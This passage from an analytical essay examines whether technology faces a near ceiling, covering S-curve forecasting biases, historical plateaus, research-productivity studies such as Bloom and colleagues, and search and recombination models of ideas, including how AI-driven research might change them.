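After 30 years of growth, the two technologies' levels differ by only 6%, although one can still improve thirteenfold and the other more than a hundredfold. A forecaster measuring to within 10% could not tell them apart. In practice, telling them apart is even harder because the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower rate with a higher limit can fit just as well.

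*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem can be worse than this. A logistic curve slows very slightly from the beginning, so perfect measurements would reveal its limit. But the paper also describes an S-curve in which growth is purely exponential until the technology reaches half its limit. Before that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements could not reveal the limit.

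The estimates also tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits to early data usually put the turning point close to the present and the limit at about twice the current level, whatever the true values are. They suggest treating the estimated limit as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow abruptly.

Their main historical example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters repeatedly announced that the world peak was imminent, but production kept rising. In another case, a paper from July 2020 used a logistic curve to forecast a worldwide total of 14 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 there had already been at least ten times that many cases.

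The method works better once most of the curve has been observed. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) simulated growth and found that data from the early and middle stages gave an extremely wide range for the limit. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fitted a logistic curve to American oil from traditional wells when 85% of the curve was complete, and estimated the final total to within 2.8%.

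The oil estimate applies to only one method of extraction. American production as a whole later passed its 1970 peak because companies learned to fracture shale rock. A curve fitted to the old method could be accurate to within 3% and still not predict the new one. Huebner's curve is similarly projected from the kinds of invention that people had made by 2003. Huebner also puts technology at 85%, and so might claim similar precision, but only for those kinds of invention.

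### Other curves, other ceilings

Analysts who fit other curves to the history of technology get very different dates. Modis told Adler that the world was then at the peak of its rate of change, with as much change ahead as behind. That would put the limit at twice the 2005 level, compared with Huebner's 1.18 times. S-curve fits also tend to give this result when the data barely constrain the limit, so the estimate deserves caution even though it sounds moderate.

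Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, counted how often technology had moved into a new phase over the past 40,000 years. They fitted a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date, and it matched the data almost perfectly. The date was in the early twenty-second century. An earlier version of the work, *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2020), gave the date as 2106 and interpreted it as the period when the trend will bend, since infinite progress is impossible. The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' own theory defines the phases and there are no more than 24 of them.

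These three forecasts put the peak rate of progress at 1873, about 2005 and about 2106. They don't strictly contradict each other, because they use different measures, but a method whose results span more than two centuries can't establish that the ceiling is near.

Some researchers now apply S-curves to AI itself. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) analyses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a person. The paper combines one S-curve for basic language models with another for reasoning, the ability of newer models to work through a problem in steps. It estimates that progress in basic models began to slow just after the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024. It forecasts that progress in reasoning will soon slow too, leading to a plateau "in the near future".

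The forecast puts the turning point close to the present, which is the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe. It also assumes that no third source of improvement will follow the first two. The paper appeared in February 2026, and AI models were still improving quickly at the end of that year.

### Plateaus that ended

Progress may start again even after it has visibly stopped. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects eleven series of measurements, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, the length of bridges and the brightness of artificial light. Judging by eye, its author, Jeffrey Heninger, found 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. Two of the plateaus, both in particle accelerator energy, were slowdowns rather than complete stops.

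Fifteen of the 18 plateaus ended within the data. The other three were still going when their series stopped. Two of these, in the efficiency of tractors and of steam power plants, come from series that end in 1970, so they don't show what happened next. The third was in the greatest distance people had travelled from Earth, a record Apollo 13 set in 1970. That record stood until April 2026, when Artemis II flew around the moon, as Strickland (2026) reported in *Artemis II astronauts break Apollo distance record on historic flyby*.

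Some plateaus ended because people found a different way of doing the job. The altitude record stood still for 16 years after 1935, until rocket planes flew higher than balloons. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, stalled for 27 years from 1988, until physicists tried hydrogen compounds under very high pressure. AI Impacts suggests that engineers generally refine a basic design until it is as good as it can be, and that progress resumes when a new design replaces it. AI that could search for new designs might shorten such plateaus.

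Other plateaus ended when somebody decided to pay for a new project. The record for the tallest structure barely moved for 46 years after 1963, until Dubai built the Burj Khalifa. Engineers could have built higher sooner, but there was little reason to. Artemis II likewise flew to the moon with Apollo's basic design, a capsule on top of a large rocket. A shortage of money or interest can look like a technological ceiling in a graph of records. Other causes of plateaus that AI Impacts mentions are regulation, changes in fuel prices and the Second World War, which drew researchers to other work.

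The advance that ends a plateau can also be very small. Strickland gives Artemis II's expected maximum distance as 252,760 miles, less than 2% farther than Apollo 13's. The eleven series are not a fair sample of technology. Several come from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in progress, which would tend to favour technologies that stalled and then improved suddenly. The sample leaves out technologies such as cups and chairs, for which nobody keeps world records and where a plateau might well be permanent.

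## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Graphs of a technology's performance don't show how much work each improvement took. A technology can improve at the same rate for decades while the number of people working on it grows many times over. Economists have therefore tried to measure the effort as well as the results.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Bloom and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2020) is the most influential attempt to answer that question. It measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it.

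Counting researchers is the harder part, because job titles change and some researchers are much better than others. Bloom and colleagues instead divide research spending by the going wage for highly educated workers. If such workers earn $100,000 a year, a company that spends $100 million a year on research counts as having 1,000 researchers, even if it spends some of that money on equipment. For computer chips, they added up the research budgets of the major chip companies, such as Intel and Samsung, and of the firms that make their machinery.

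"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" studies individual products because figures for the whole economy can mislead. If the number of researchers and the number of products both doubled, each product would have as many researchers as before and might improve just as fast. National growth would stay the same, so research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, would seem to have halved even though no product had become harder to improve. An increase in the number of products can't explain a fall in research productivity within a single product.

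| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Yields of major US crops | 1969 to 2009 | up 6- to 24-fold | down by similar factors |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970 to 2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |

Most of the fall in research productivity for the US economy comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. Productivity growth slowed only by a factor of about 1.8, and multiplying the two gives the 41-fold fall. Growth in crop yields held steady at about 1.5% a year. According to the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, there are two counts of crop researchers. The narrow one covers breeding and engineering better plants, and the broad one adds work on pesticides and fertilisers.

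The decline in research productivity is less consistent in medicine. Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life patients gained with the number of clinical trials published. By this measure, research productivity on cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. Each cancer trial corresponded to more than eight extra years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. So research in a field can get easier before it gets harder, perhaps because early discoveries give researchers better tools.

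Among publicly traded companies, research productivity fell by about 10% a year on average, and it fell at more than 85% of them. This is the weakest of the results because it measures new ideas by growth in things like sales and employment, and a company's sales depend on many things besides its research.

### What an 18-fold fall means

If 100 researchers had worked on chips in 1971 and raised the number of transistors on a chip by 35% that year, each would have contributed about a third of a percentage point. If 1,800 researchers had achieved the same 35% growth in 2014, each would have contributed about a fiftieth of a percentage point. At that rate of decline, research productivity halves about every ten years.

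But those 1,800 people were working on a much better chip. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, a chip in 2014 held about three billion, and a 35% improvement added another billion. That is nearly 600,000 transistors per researcher, compared with 3.5 in 1971.

The fishing-out effect, β, is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth in technology. For chips, that is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. Crop yields grew by 1.5% a year while research effort grew by between 4.5% and 8%, which implies a β of roughly 3 to 5, at or above the figure for the US economy. By this measure, ideas have become harder to find more slowly in chips than in the other fields, even though chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find.

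### Percentages or fixed amounts

Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper, grants that progress is getting harder by this standard but asks why anyone should use it. Suppose a research team raises a worker's output from $10 an hour to $11, a 10% gain, and an equally good team later raises it from $100 to $101, a 1% gain. Measured in percentages, research productivity has fallen by nine-tenths, although both teams added a dollar an hour.

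The equation for the growth of ideas provides a test of this objection. With a constant number of researchers, absolute gains stay constant over time if β is exactly 1, increase if it is below 1, and shrink if it is above 1. The objection is therefore very strong for chips, where each researcher added about 160,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971.

Measuring technological progress in absolute rather than percentage terms makes the decline in research productivity smaller for both the economy as a whole and crops, but doesn't remove it. For the economy, a 41-fold fall in research productivity with a β of about 3 implies that the level of technology rose 3.3-fold. Since percentage growth slowed by a factor of 1.8, the absolute gain in technology each year roughly doubled. Research effort rose 23-fold, however, so the absolute gain per researcher fell by a factor of about 12. For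 crops, it fell by a factor of between 3 and 13.

Percentages are also the right unit for some purposes. To forecast whether AI will make the economy grow by 2% or 20% a year, a forecaster needs to know how much research each percentage point of growth will require. The absolute gain matters more to a patient waiting for a treatment or a farmer deciding what to plant.

### Whether the shortage is of ideas or of growth

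Another criticism is that Bloom and colleagues infer new ideas from the growth they are supposed to cause, instead of observing them directly. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk gives a hypothetical example in which plant breeders produce better seeds every year, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or don't want the risk. Yields would stagnate, and the breeders would appear to have run out of ideas.

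In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched American patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021. They used the matched records to try to separate two questions, whether research was still producing patents and whether patents were still followed by growth.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about 50%. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research budget by 10% later obtained about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s it obtained 4.6% more. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that relationship didn't weaken.

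Earlier research found that patents per dollar had fallen, and Fort and colleagues find the same when they look only at publicly listed companies. But those companies' share of patents has shrunk. Most earlier work also concentrated on manufacturers, whose share of breakthrough patents (those whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones) fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s. By the 2010s, firms in information industries such as software and telecommunications produced 37% of them. A study that looked mainly at manufacturers would therefore miss much of recent invention.

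The results for breakthroughs are less encouraging than Asterisk's essay suggests. The 2026 version of the paper by Fort and colleagues describes a surge in breakthroughs per research dollar during the boom in personal computers and the internet, then a steep fall that left the series somewhere above its starting point. The essay, which relied on a 2025 draft, says that firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977. Fort and colleagues also looked for declines that affected all firms regardless of how much they spent. They found clear declines in only two of 18 tests, but one of these was the most obvious test, which compares patents granted with research spending.

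Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret and patent others mainly to obstruct competitors. Fort and colleagues answer that if patents had become less meaningful, their link with growth should have weakened. This is a good reply, but the link may also exist because successful firms can afford more patents.

A larger difficulty is that patents per dollar can rise while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls. Suppose patents per dollar rise 1.5-fold while the total stock of patented ideas triples. Each dollar then buys more patents but increases the stock by only half as large a percentage as before, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. Ideas are then getting easier to find as measured by patents per dollar and harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' definition, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

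*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) uses Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and finds that research raised a firm's productivity by more at the end of the period than at the start. But research became obsolete sooner, and rivalry between firms over technology increased sharply. If one company's better product mainly replaces another company's slightly older one, both can get good returns from research while the economy gains little.

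### What markets might be doing wrong

If firms are as inventive as ever, something else must be holding back growth. Fort and colleagues find that after 2002, factors common to all firms pulled growth down, regardless of the effect of the firms' own patents. According to an article in Asterisk, the cause is that markets no longer move business towards the best firms.

For example, suppose one firm produces 20 units per worker, another produces 10, and each employs half the workforce. The average is 15. If both firms improve by 10%, to 22 and 11, but the better firm's share of workers drops to 35%, the average falls to 14.9 even though both firms improved. Asterisk cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues that found a similar pattern, in which firms kept improving at the old rate but the less productive firms' share grew.

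Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* emphasises a different failure, the slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest. Goldschlag works at the group, a think tank, so the article isn't independent support for the study. It says that leading firms seem to be doing fine while the others fall further behind. That would count against a shortage of ideas, which should slow the leaders too. But this pattern doesn't fit easily with Asterisk's account, in which unproductive firms keep their markets and better ones can't displace them. Both failures might exist in different industries, but neither article shows how much of the slowdown each would explain.

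Some of the evidence for bad markets would fit a shortage of good ideas equally well. Asterisk reports that a company's share price now rises less when it obtains a patent, and takes this to mean that markets reward invention less. It could also mean that investors think the inventions are worth less. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the drag on all firms could come from weaker spillovers, meaning that each firm benefits less from other firms' ideas. In most growth models, research raises living standards mainly through spillovers. If they are shrinking, the problem is at least partly with the ideas.

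Markets can't explain the result for chips in any case, because density is a physical property that doesn't depend on who buys the chips or whether anyone uses them well.

### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Another group of researchers has looked for a decline in the kind of work that scientists and inventors produce. They use the CD index, which measures whether a paper displaced the work it built on. The calculation takes all later papers that cite either the original paper or anything in its list of references, usually within five years, and sorts them by which they cite:

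CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If ten later papers divide into six, two and two, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that all the later papers cite the paper and none of its references, and a score of −1 means that they all cite both.

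In 2023, three researchers applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Average scores for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, and scores for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same, however, and the average fell because the number of less disruptive papers grew so much.

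Critics found a fault in the data. If a database has no record of a paper's references, it can't count later citations to them, so B and R are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are much more common for old papers than for recent ones, so measured disruption would fall over time even if science hadn't changed. The critics attributed the reported decline to this. The original team replied that a substantial decline remains when they leave out papers with no recorded references.

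Authors also cite many more papers than they used to, which lowers the score. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely later work is to cite something on it, and this raises B and R. Breakthrough patents, which researchers identify from patent text rather than citations, rose and fell with the internet boom instead of declining steadily. A small decline in disruptiveness seems plausible, but the 90% figure shouldn't count for much in an argument about ceilings.

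### The rival causes, and what AI would do about each

If research has become less productive, how much AI could help depends heavily on why, because AI would remove some obstacles but not others.

The usual explanation is that people found the easy ideas first. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in economics. They sorted 300,000 articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics, and found that a typical topic's share of the field's output grows, peaks and then declines. The field kept growing because economists moved on to other topics. Drug research may be similar. Fort and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that chemists discovered new functional groups, the working parts of drug molecules, at a declining rate, but made up for it by developing drugs that combined known groups.

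AI can't make hard ideas easy to find, but it can greatly increase research effort. American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take about 160 years. A sudden increase of that size could achieve as much as the gradual one if AI can open up new topics, but would achieve less if AI only exhausts the existing ones sooner.

A second possible cause is the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates discoveries, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) found in 2009 that inventors were making their first invention at older ages and working in larger teams. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* reports similar signs in AI research, where the average paper had more co-authors and cited more earlier work in 2023 than in 1983.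 Longer reference lists are weak evidence, though, because search engines have made papers much easier to find.

Extra years of study can't account for much of the decline on their own. Someone who starts research at 35 instead of 30 and retires at 65 loses only a seventh of their career. Specialisation could reduce each researcher's output more. If a project that one person used to understand now needs five specialists, each contributes a fifth as much even if they never misunderstand each other. AI would help with this growing burden of knowledge more than with any other cause of the decline, since developers train a model once and can then run as many copies as they can afford, each with the same knowledge of every field. It wouldn't help with knowledge that nobody has written down.

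The growth in the number of researchers may also have lowered their average ability. If the most talented people would have become researchers anyway, expanding the profession brings in people who are less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), cited by Fort and colleagues, argue that this can reduce research productivity, but only temporarily. Copies of an AI system would all be equally able, so using more of them for research would not lower their average ability.

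Other explanations concern institutions. *Draft for comment*, an essay on whether stagnation is inevitable, contrasts Gordon's view with the economist Tyler Cowen's expectation that America will recover. Reformers blame peer review, cautious funding bodies and the culture of universities, but fewer measurements support these explanations than support the burden of knowledge. AI could write grant applications and referee papers, but it could not make funding bodies take risks, and it might only increase the number of applications they reject.

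Some economists suspect that research productivity has fallen because of a shortage of equipment. In their models, research requires both researchers and laboratories, and productivity falls when investment in laboratories doesn't keep up with the number of researchers. AI would make the shortage worse at first, because it would multiply the number of researchers without adding microscopes or test reactors.

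If weak competition is the main cause, AI systems that do research would add ideas to an economy that already makes poor use of the ones it has. The Economic Innovation Group argues that even millions of artificial geniuses might not bring a productivity boom for this reason. It also mentions slower growth of the labour force, which has reduced the number of new companies, and the political connections of large firms. AI could help, for instance by giving small firms expertise that only large ones can afford today, but it could also strengthen established firms if they own the best systems.

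More than one of these causes could have contributed, and nobody has worked out how much of the 41-fold fall in research productivity is due to each. Only one of them, the easy ideas running out, has much to do with a technological ceiling. To the extent that the others are responsible, the remaining ideas are easier to find than the fall suggests.

### Why rising costs don't reveal a ceiling

Even if easy ideas running out explained the entire decline, the figures would still be compatible with a nearby ceiling, a distant one, or none.

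The table compares three hypothetical worlds. In each, technology is set at 1 in the 1930s and reaches 3.3 by the end of the data. Each entry is the research effort needed for the same percentage improvement. The first world has no ceiling and a β of 3.1. The second has a β of 2.9 and a ceiling at 3.6 times the latest level, with the simple damping described earlier. The third has a β of 1.8 and a ceiling only 18% above the latest level, where Huebner's estimate would put it.

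| Level of technology | No ceiling | Ceiling 3.6 times higher | Ceiling 18% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1930s) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 3.3 (end of the data) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 6.6 | 350 | 490 | impossible |
| 13.2 | 3,000 | impossible | impossible |

Research effort rises 40-fold by the end of the data in all three worlds. The first two never differ by more than about 4%, and no economist can measure research effort that precisely. The third differs from them by a factor of 1.6 in the middle. But American productivity growth has varied by more than that between periods, nearly halving after 2004, for example, so even the third world would be hard to rule out.

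A research force a thousand times larger could double the level of technology at a good pace in the first two worlds, but in the third it would reach the ceiling almost at once.

In 1990, each improvement in computer chips was taking more researchers than the last, but no one could have predicted from that trend when the improvements would stop. That would have required knowing the size of an atom, which limits how small a chip's components can be.

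## When a search for ideas runs out and when it does not

Economists have a statistical model of why ideas get harder to find. In the model, researchers draw techniques at random from a pool, test each one, and use only the best so far. As the best improves, fewer of the remaining techniques can beat it, so each further improvement takes more tests. Whether the search ever hits a ceiling depends on how many exceptionally good techniques the pool contains.

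### Research as repeated draws

*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) bases its model on the history of sugarcane breeding. Breeders at a station in Barbados grew seedlings from random crosses and kept the best plants. They released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. Anyone judging by those later years would have thought sugarcane was close to its ceiling.

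In 1929 the station started a second programme, which crossed plants chosen for particular traits, and within ten years it had released 14 important varieties. During that decade the old programme tested about 13,000 seedlings for each success. The new programme had a better pool of candidates and needed 1,800 seedlings for each of its first five successes, but good varieties were already getting harder to find, and each of the next nine took 2,700.

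After n draws from a pool of ideas, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/n. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) shows that this is true whatever the pool contains. Adding up these chances gives an expected 7.5 records or so in the first 1,000 draws and 14.4 in the first million, so the extra 999,000 draws produce only about seven more.

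The size of those seven improvements varies from pool to pool and depends on the upper tail, meaning the rare techniques that are far better than the rest.

### A thousand times as many draws

Suppose AI lets researchers raise the total number of draws from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The table shows the result for three pools. In the even pool, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the exponential pool, average quality is 1 and better techniques get rapidly rarer. In the Pareto pool, the lowest quality is 1 and the exponent is 2, so techniques above any given quality become four times rarer each time that quality doubles.

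| Pool | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 1,000,000 | Improvement | Fall in percentage gain per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.1% | 1,000,000-fold |
| Exponential | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1.9-fold | 1,900-fold |
| Pareto | 56 | 1,772 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |

In the even pool, each record lands on average halfway between the old best and 1, so seven records add almost nothing. In the exponential pool, each record adds about 1. In the Pareto pool, a typical record is 65% better than the last, so seven records multiply the best by about 32.

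Research productivity falls at least a thousandfold in all three pools, but only the even pool has a ceiling. The declines economists have measured in real industries could come from any of the three.

The exponential pool has no ceiling, but it might seem to have one, because doubling the best value again, from 14.4 to 28.8, would take 1.8 trillion draws, 1.8 million times as many as before.

The Pareto pool gives the standard equation for the growth of ideas, with no duplication and with β, the fishing-out effect, equal to the pool's exponent. If β is about 3, as Jones estimates for the American economy, a thousandfold increase in total draws raises technology tenfold. Statistical studies that Kortum cites usually imply an exponent above 10, in which case the same increase would at most double technology. But with an exponent that high, industrial research explains only 10 to 20% of past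 productivity growth.

### When searching stops being worthwhile

Research can stop long before a pool of ideas runs out. Evenson and Kislev assume that researchers keep testing only while the expected benefit of another trial exceeds its cost. That benefit shrinks as technology improves, so researchers eventually stop and technology stagnates, even if the pool has no ceiling. Cheaper trials would raise this economic limit.

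How far the stopping point moves also depends on the tail. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and a trial costs 0.01, in the same units as the technology's yearly income. By Evenson and Kislev's rule, research stops at a quality of 0.968 in the even pool, 7.6 in the exponential pool and 2,000 in the Pareto pool. If AI made trials a thousand times cheaper, the stopping point would rise by 3% to 0.999 in the even pool, to 14.5 in the exponential pool, and by a factor of a thousand to 2 million in the Pareto pool.

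Basic science can restart the search by improving the pool. If it does so at a constant rate and the amount of testing also stays constant, technology eventually improves at the pace of basic science. In the exponential pool, a permanent thousandfold increase in testing then raises the level of technology once, by about 6.9, without changing its long-run growth. On this model, AI would bring a lasting acceleration if it sped up basic science, but only a burst of progress if all it did was test more candidates.

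Crop breeding provides some evidence that better pools matter. *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (Evenson and Kislev, 2005) examines new varieties of ten food crops in developing countries. International research centres employed less than 5% of the scientists, but 36% of the varieties came from crosses made at the centres, and another 20% had a parent from one. National breeders got diminishing returns from hiring more staff, while new genetic material from abroad "recharged" their search. The centres may also have had better scientists and more money, so the percentages may overstate the effect of the genetic material alone.

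### When possible combinations outnumber the tests

New techniques can also come from combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares this process to plant breeders cross-pollinating existing varieties, and argues that growth is ultimately limited less by a shortage of potential ideas than by people's ability to make them usable.

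In an example from Clancy's *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, testing them all adds 49 new ideas, which can then combine with the rest. The number of ideas grows modestly for several rounds and then very quickly. The fifth round has 1.6 million new pairs to test, and the sixth has 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the whole American economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year. From then on, progress depends on the budget for testing, and most combinations go untried.

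If AI cut the cost of a test to $1,000, the same economy could afford 21 billion tests a year. That would be enough to test every pair in the sixth round, but not the roughly 1.2 trillion pairs in the seventh. Making tests a thousand times cheaper would therefore allow only one more complete round. It would still produce a thousand times as many new ideas each year, because the model assumes that the share of pairs that work stays at 1%.

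The fixed 1% guarantees by assumption that ideas never run out. In other versions of Weitzman's model, combining ideas gets harder as they become more complex, and growth can stop.

### When combinations make up for a thin tail

In Weitzman's example, an idea either works or doesn't. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, instead gives each combination a quality drawn from a probability distribution and assumes that people use only the best one. A combination is like a recipe that includes or leaves out each available ingredient, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes.

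Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and twenty make just over a million. That is roughly the thousandfold increase in the table above, and in the exponential pool it raises the best recipe from 7.5 to 14.4. Forty ingredients make about a trillion recipes and raise the best to 28. Technology improves almost in proportion to the number of ingredients, even though excellent recipes are extremely rare.

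This matters because Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) relied on a Pareto pool to explain steady growth. If the number of draws grows by a constant percentage each year, tails thinner than Pareto make growth fade. Jones's theorem covers many kinds of tail, and the next table lists the long-run results from the thinnest tail to the fattest. The Gompertz curve, which demographers use for human lifespans, has a thinner tail than the normal (bell) curve. In a lognormal pool, the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve.

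| Pool | Draws grow by a steady percentage | Ingredients grow by a steady percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Growth fades at the ceiling | Growth fades at the ceiling |
| Gompertz | Growth fades | Growth fades |
| Normal | Growth fades | Steady growth, at half the rate of ingredients |
| Exponential | Growth fades | Steady growth, at the rate of ingredients |
| Lognormal | Growth fades | Growth accelerates |
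| Pareto | Steady growth | Growth explodes |

Recombining ideas can make up for a thin tail, where very good ideas are rare, but it can't exceed a fixed upper limit. If no recipe can score above 1, even a trillion trillion recipes won't include one that scores 2.

Jones assumes a fixed pool containing every recipe anyone will ever try. On this view, the smartphone came late because it needed telephones and semiconductors as ingredients, not because the pool improved. The number of ingredients also has to keep growing by a steady percentage, which isn't guaranteed.

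Chemists increasingly develop drugs by recombining known functional groups. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) found that 79% of new anti-allergy drugs between 1990 and 2010 recombined known groups, while only 13% introduced a new one. In Teng's model of the industry, growth continues because there are more and more groups to recombine. Without recombination, growth would fall by 80% at first and eventually to zero.

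This suggests that progress may continue even when new ingredients are scarce, though a new combination isn't necessarily a better medicine. Teng also found that, among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups raised share prices more and were cited more often by later patents.

### Whether most combinations are worthless

The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected by asking whether most combinations are like chicken ice cream. That may not matter much. If 99.9% of recipes were worthless and the rest came from the exponential pool, a million recipes would contain a thousand serious ones. The best would be 7.5 instead of 14.4, but each new ingredient would still double the number of serious recipes, so growth would continue at the same pace.

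The objection is much stronger if complicated recipes are especially likely to fail. Suppose only pairs of ingredients work. Ten ingredients make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so the best recipe improves from 4.4 to 5.8 instead of from 7.5 to 14.4. The number of useful recipes then grows too slowly to make up for a thin tail, and progress fades.

Someone also has to sort through the recipes, and with forty ingredients, adding one more creates another trillion. Jones replies that people can reject bad combinations such as chicken ice cream at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves and often still find the best one. Doubling the number of recipes produces only about 0.7 new records on average (recipes better than all earlier ones), so the number that deserve serious work stays manageable.

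The reply depends on people recognising good recipes with almost no money or thought. If each recipe took even a little of either to assess, the total needed would eventually grow faster than any economy growing at a steady rate, and progress would slow. Even an AI couldn't check every recipe, since 266 ingredients make about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Cheaper proposals or cheaper tests

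If a laboratory has $1 million and each candidate costs $100 to propose and $900 to test, it can afford 1,000 candidates. If AI made the proposals free, the laboratory could test 1,111. The expected value of the best candidate would rise from 7.5 to 7.6 in the exponential pool and from 56 to 59 in the Pareto pool, so free proposals achieve very little unless tests also become cheaper.

Better suggestions could reduce the number of tests needed. If an AI could discard 999 of every 1,000 candidates without ever losing the best one, testing 1,000 candidates would be as good as testing a million. Replacing physical tests with accurate simulations could have a similar effect. Clancy argues more generally that machines that can't run experiments could still greatly speed up research if more analysis can substitute for some of the experiments.

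Such predictions are possible because similar recipes tend to give similar results. Jones's model leaves this out by treating every recipe as an independent draw, but a chemist who has seen one compound fail knows something about similar compounds. Screening relies on this similarity, so it is unreliable for the most unusual candidates, which resemble few known examples and might include the best ones.

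Even perfect screening only gets researchers further into the tail of the same pool. The gain would be 32-fold in the Pareto pool and 0.1% in the even pool, the same as from running a thousand times as many tests.

### When automation shortens the leap

More research may also change which combinations people try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge when they work. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until the next innovation replaces its product.

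In the model, AI makes all ideas easier to combine, especially distant ones. With the standard settings, going from no automation to full automation roughly doubles the success rate for ideas one unit apart and multiplies it by seven for ideas three units apart.

AI makes it easier for firms to combine distant ideas, and at first they choose more distant combinations. But AI also helps their competitors, and a distant combination gives them more to build on. A firm that makes one can therefore expect to lose its monopoly sooner. Once that threat outweighs the advantage AI gives the firm, it chooses ideas that are closer together.

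With the standard settings, researchers choose the most distant combinations when AI does about 80% of research tasks. Beyond that point, they choose closer combinations, but knowledge growth still speeds up because these smaller innovations arrive more often. In another version, distant combinations are more valuable but also help rivals more, and competing researchers get in each other's way less. Researchers then choose the most distant combinations at about 25% automation. The growth rate of knowledge peaks at about 70% automation and then falls.

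Bazzichi and colleagues chose the settings for illustration and didn't estimate them from data, so the slowdown is a possibility rather than a forecast. The reversal in distance disappears if distant combinations create no extra opportunities for rivals, or if crowding among researchers is severe. When Bazzichi and colleagues let AI become steadily cheaper relative to labour, firms chose shorter leaps but knowledge grew faster.

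Nothing in the model runs out, so its slowdown comes entirely from incentives. If heavily automated research produced only small improvements, that wouldn't show that no large ones were left to find. Longer patent protection might be enough to bring large improvements back.

### What data could tell the tails apart

Patents provided the first test. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, although the number of researchers had grown enormously. Productivity kept growing at a fairly steady rate, so Kortum concluded that each patent must represent about the same percentage improvement, however advanced technology is. Only a Pareto pool has that property. However good the current best technique is, the same fraction of the techniques that beat it are at least twice as good. In the exponential pool, 37% of techniques above 1 are also above 2, but only one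 in 22,000 of those above 10 is above 20.

Patenting has since grown rapidly. The United States granted 390,000 patents in 2019, 186,000 of them to domestic inventors. Jones calculates that economic growth would be eight times faster if the average patent were still as large an improvement as before. Jones concludes that new ideas are now small and numerous, as they would be if people were combining ever more ingredients and drawing from a thin-tailed distribution.

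Changes in patent law could explain some of the increase, but patenting had already risen in 121 of 129 fields of technology between 1950 and 1990, before much of the surge. A more serious weakness is that improvements would also shrink as technology approached a ceiling, so patent counts can be evidence against a fat tail, but we can't tell from them whether the thinner tail ever ends.

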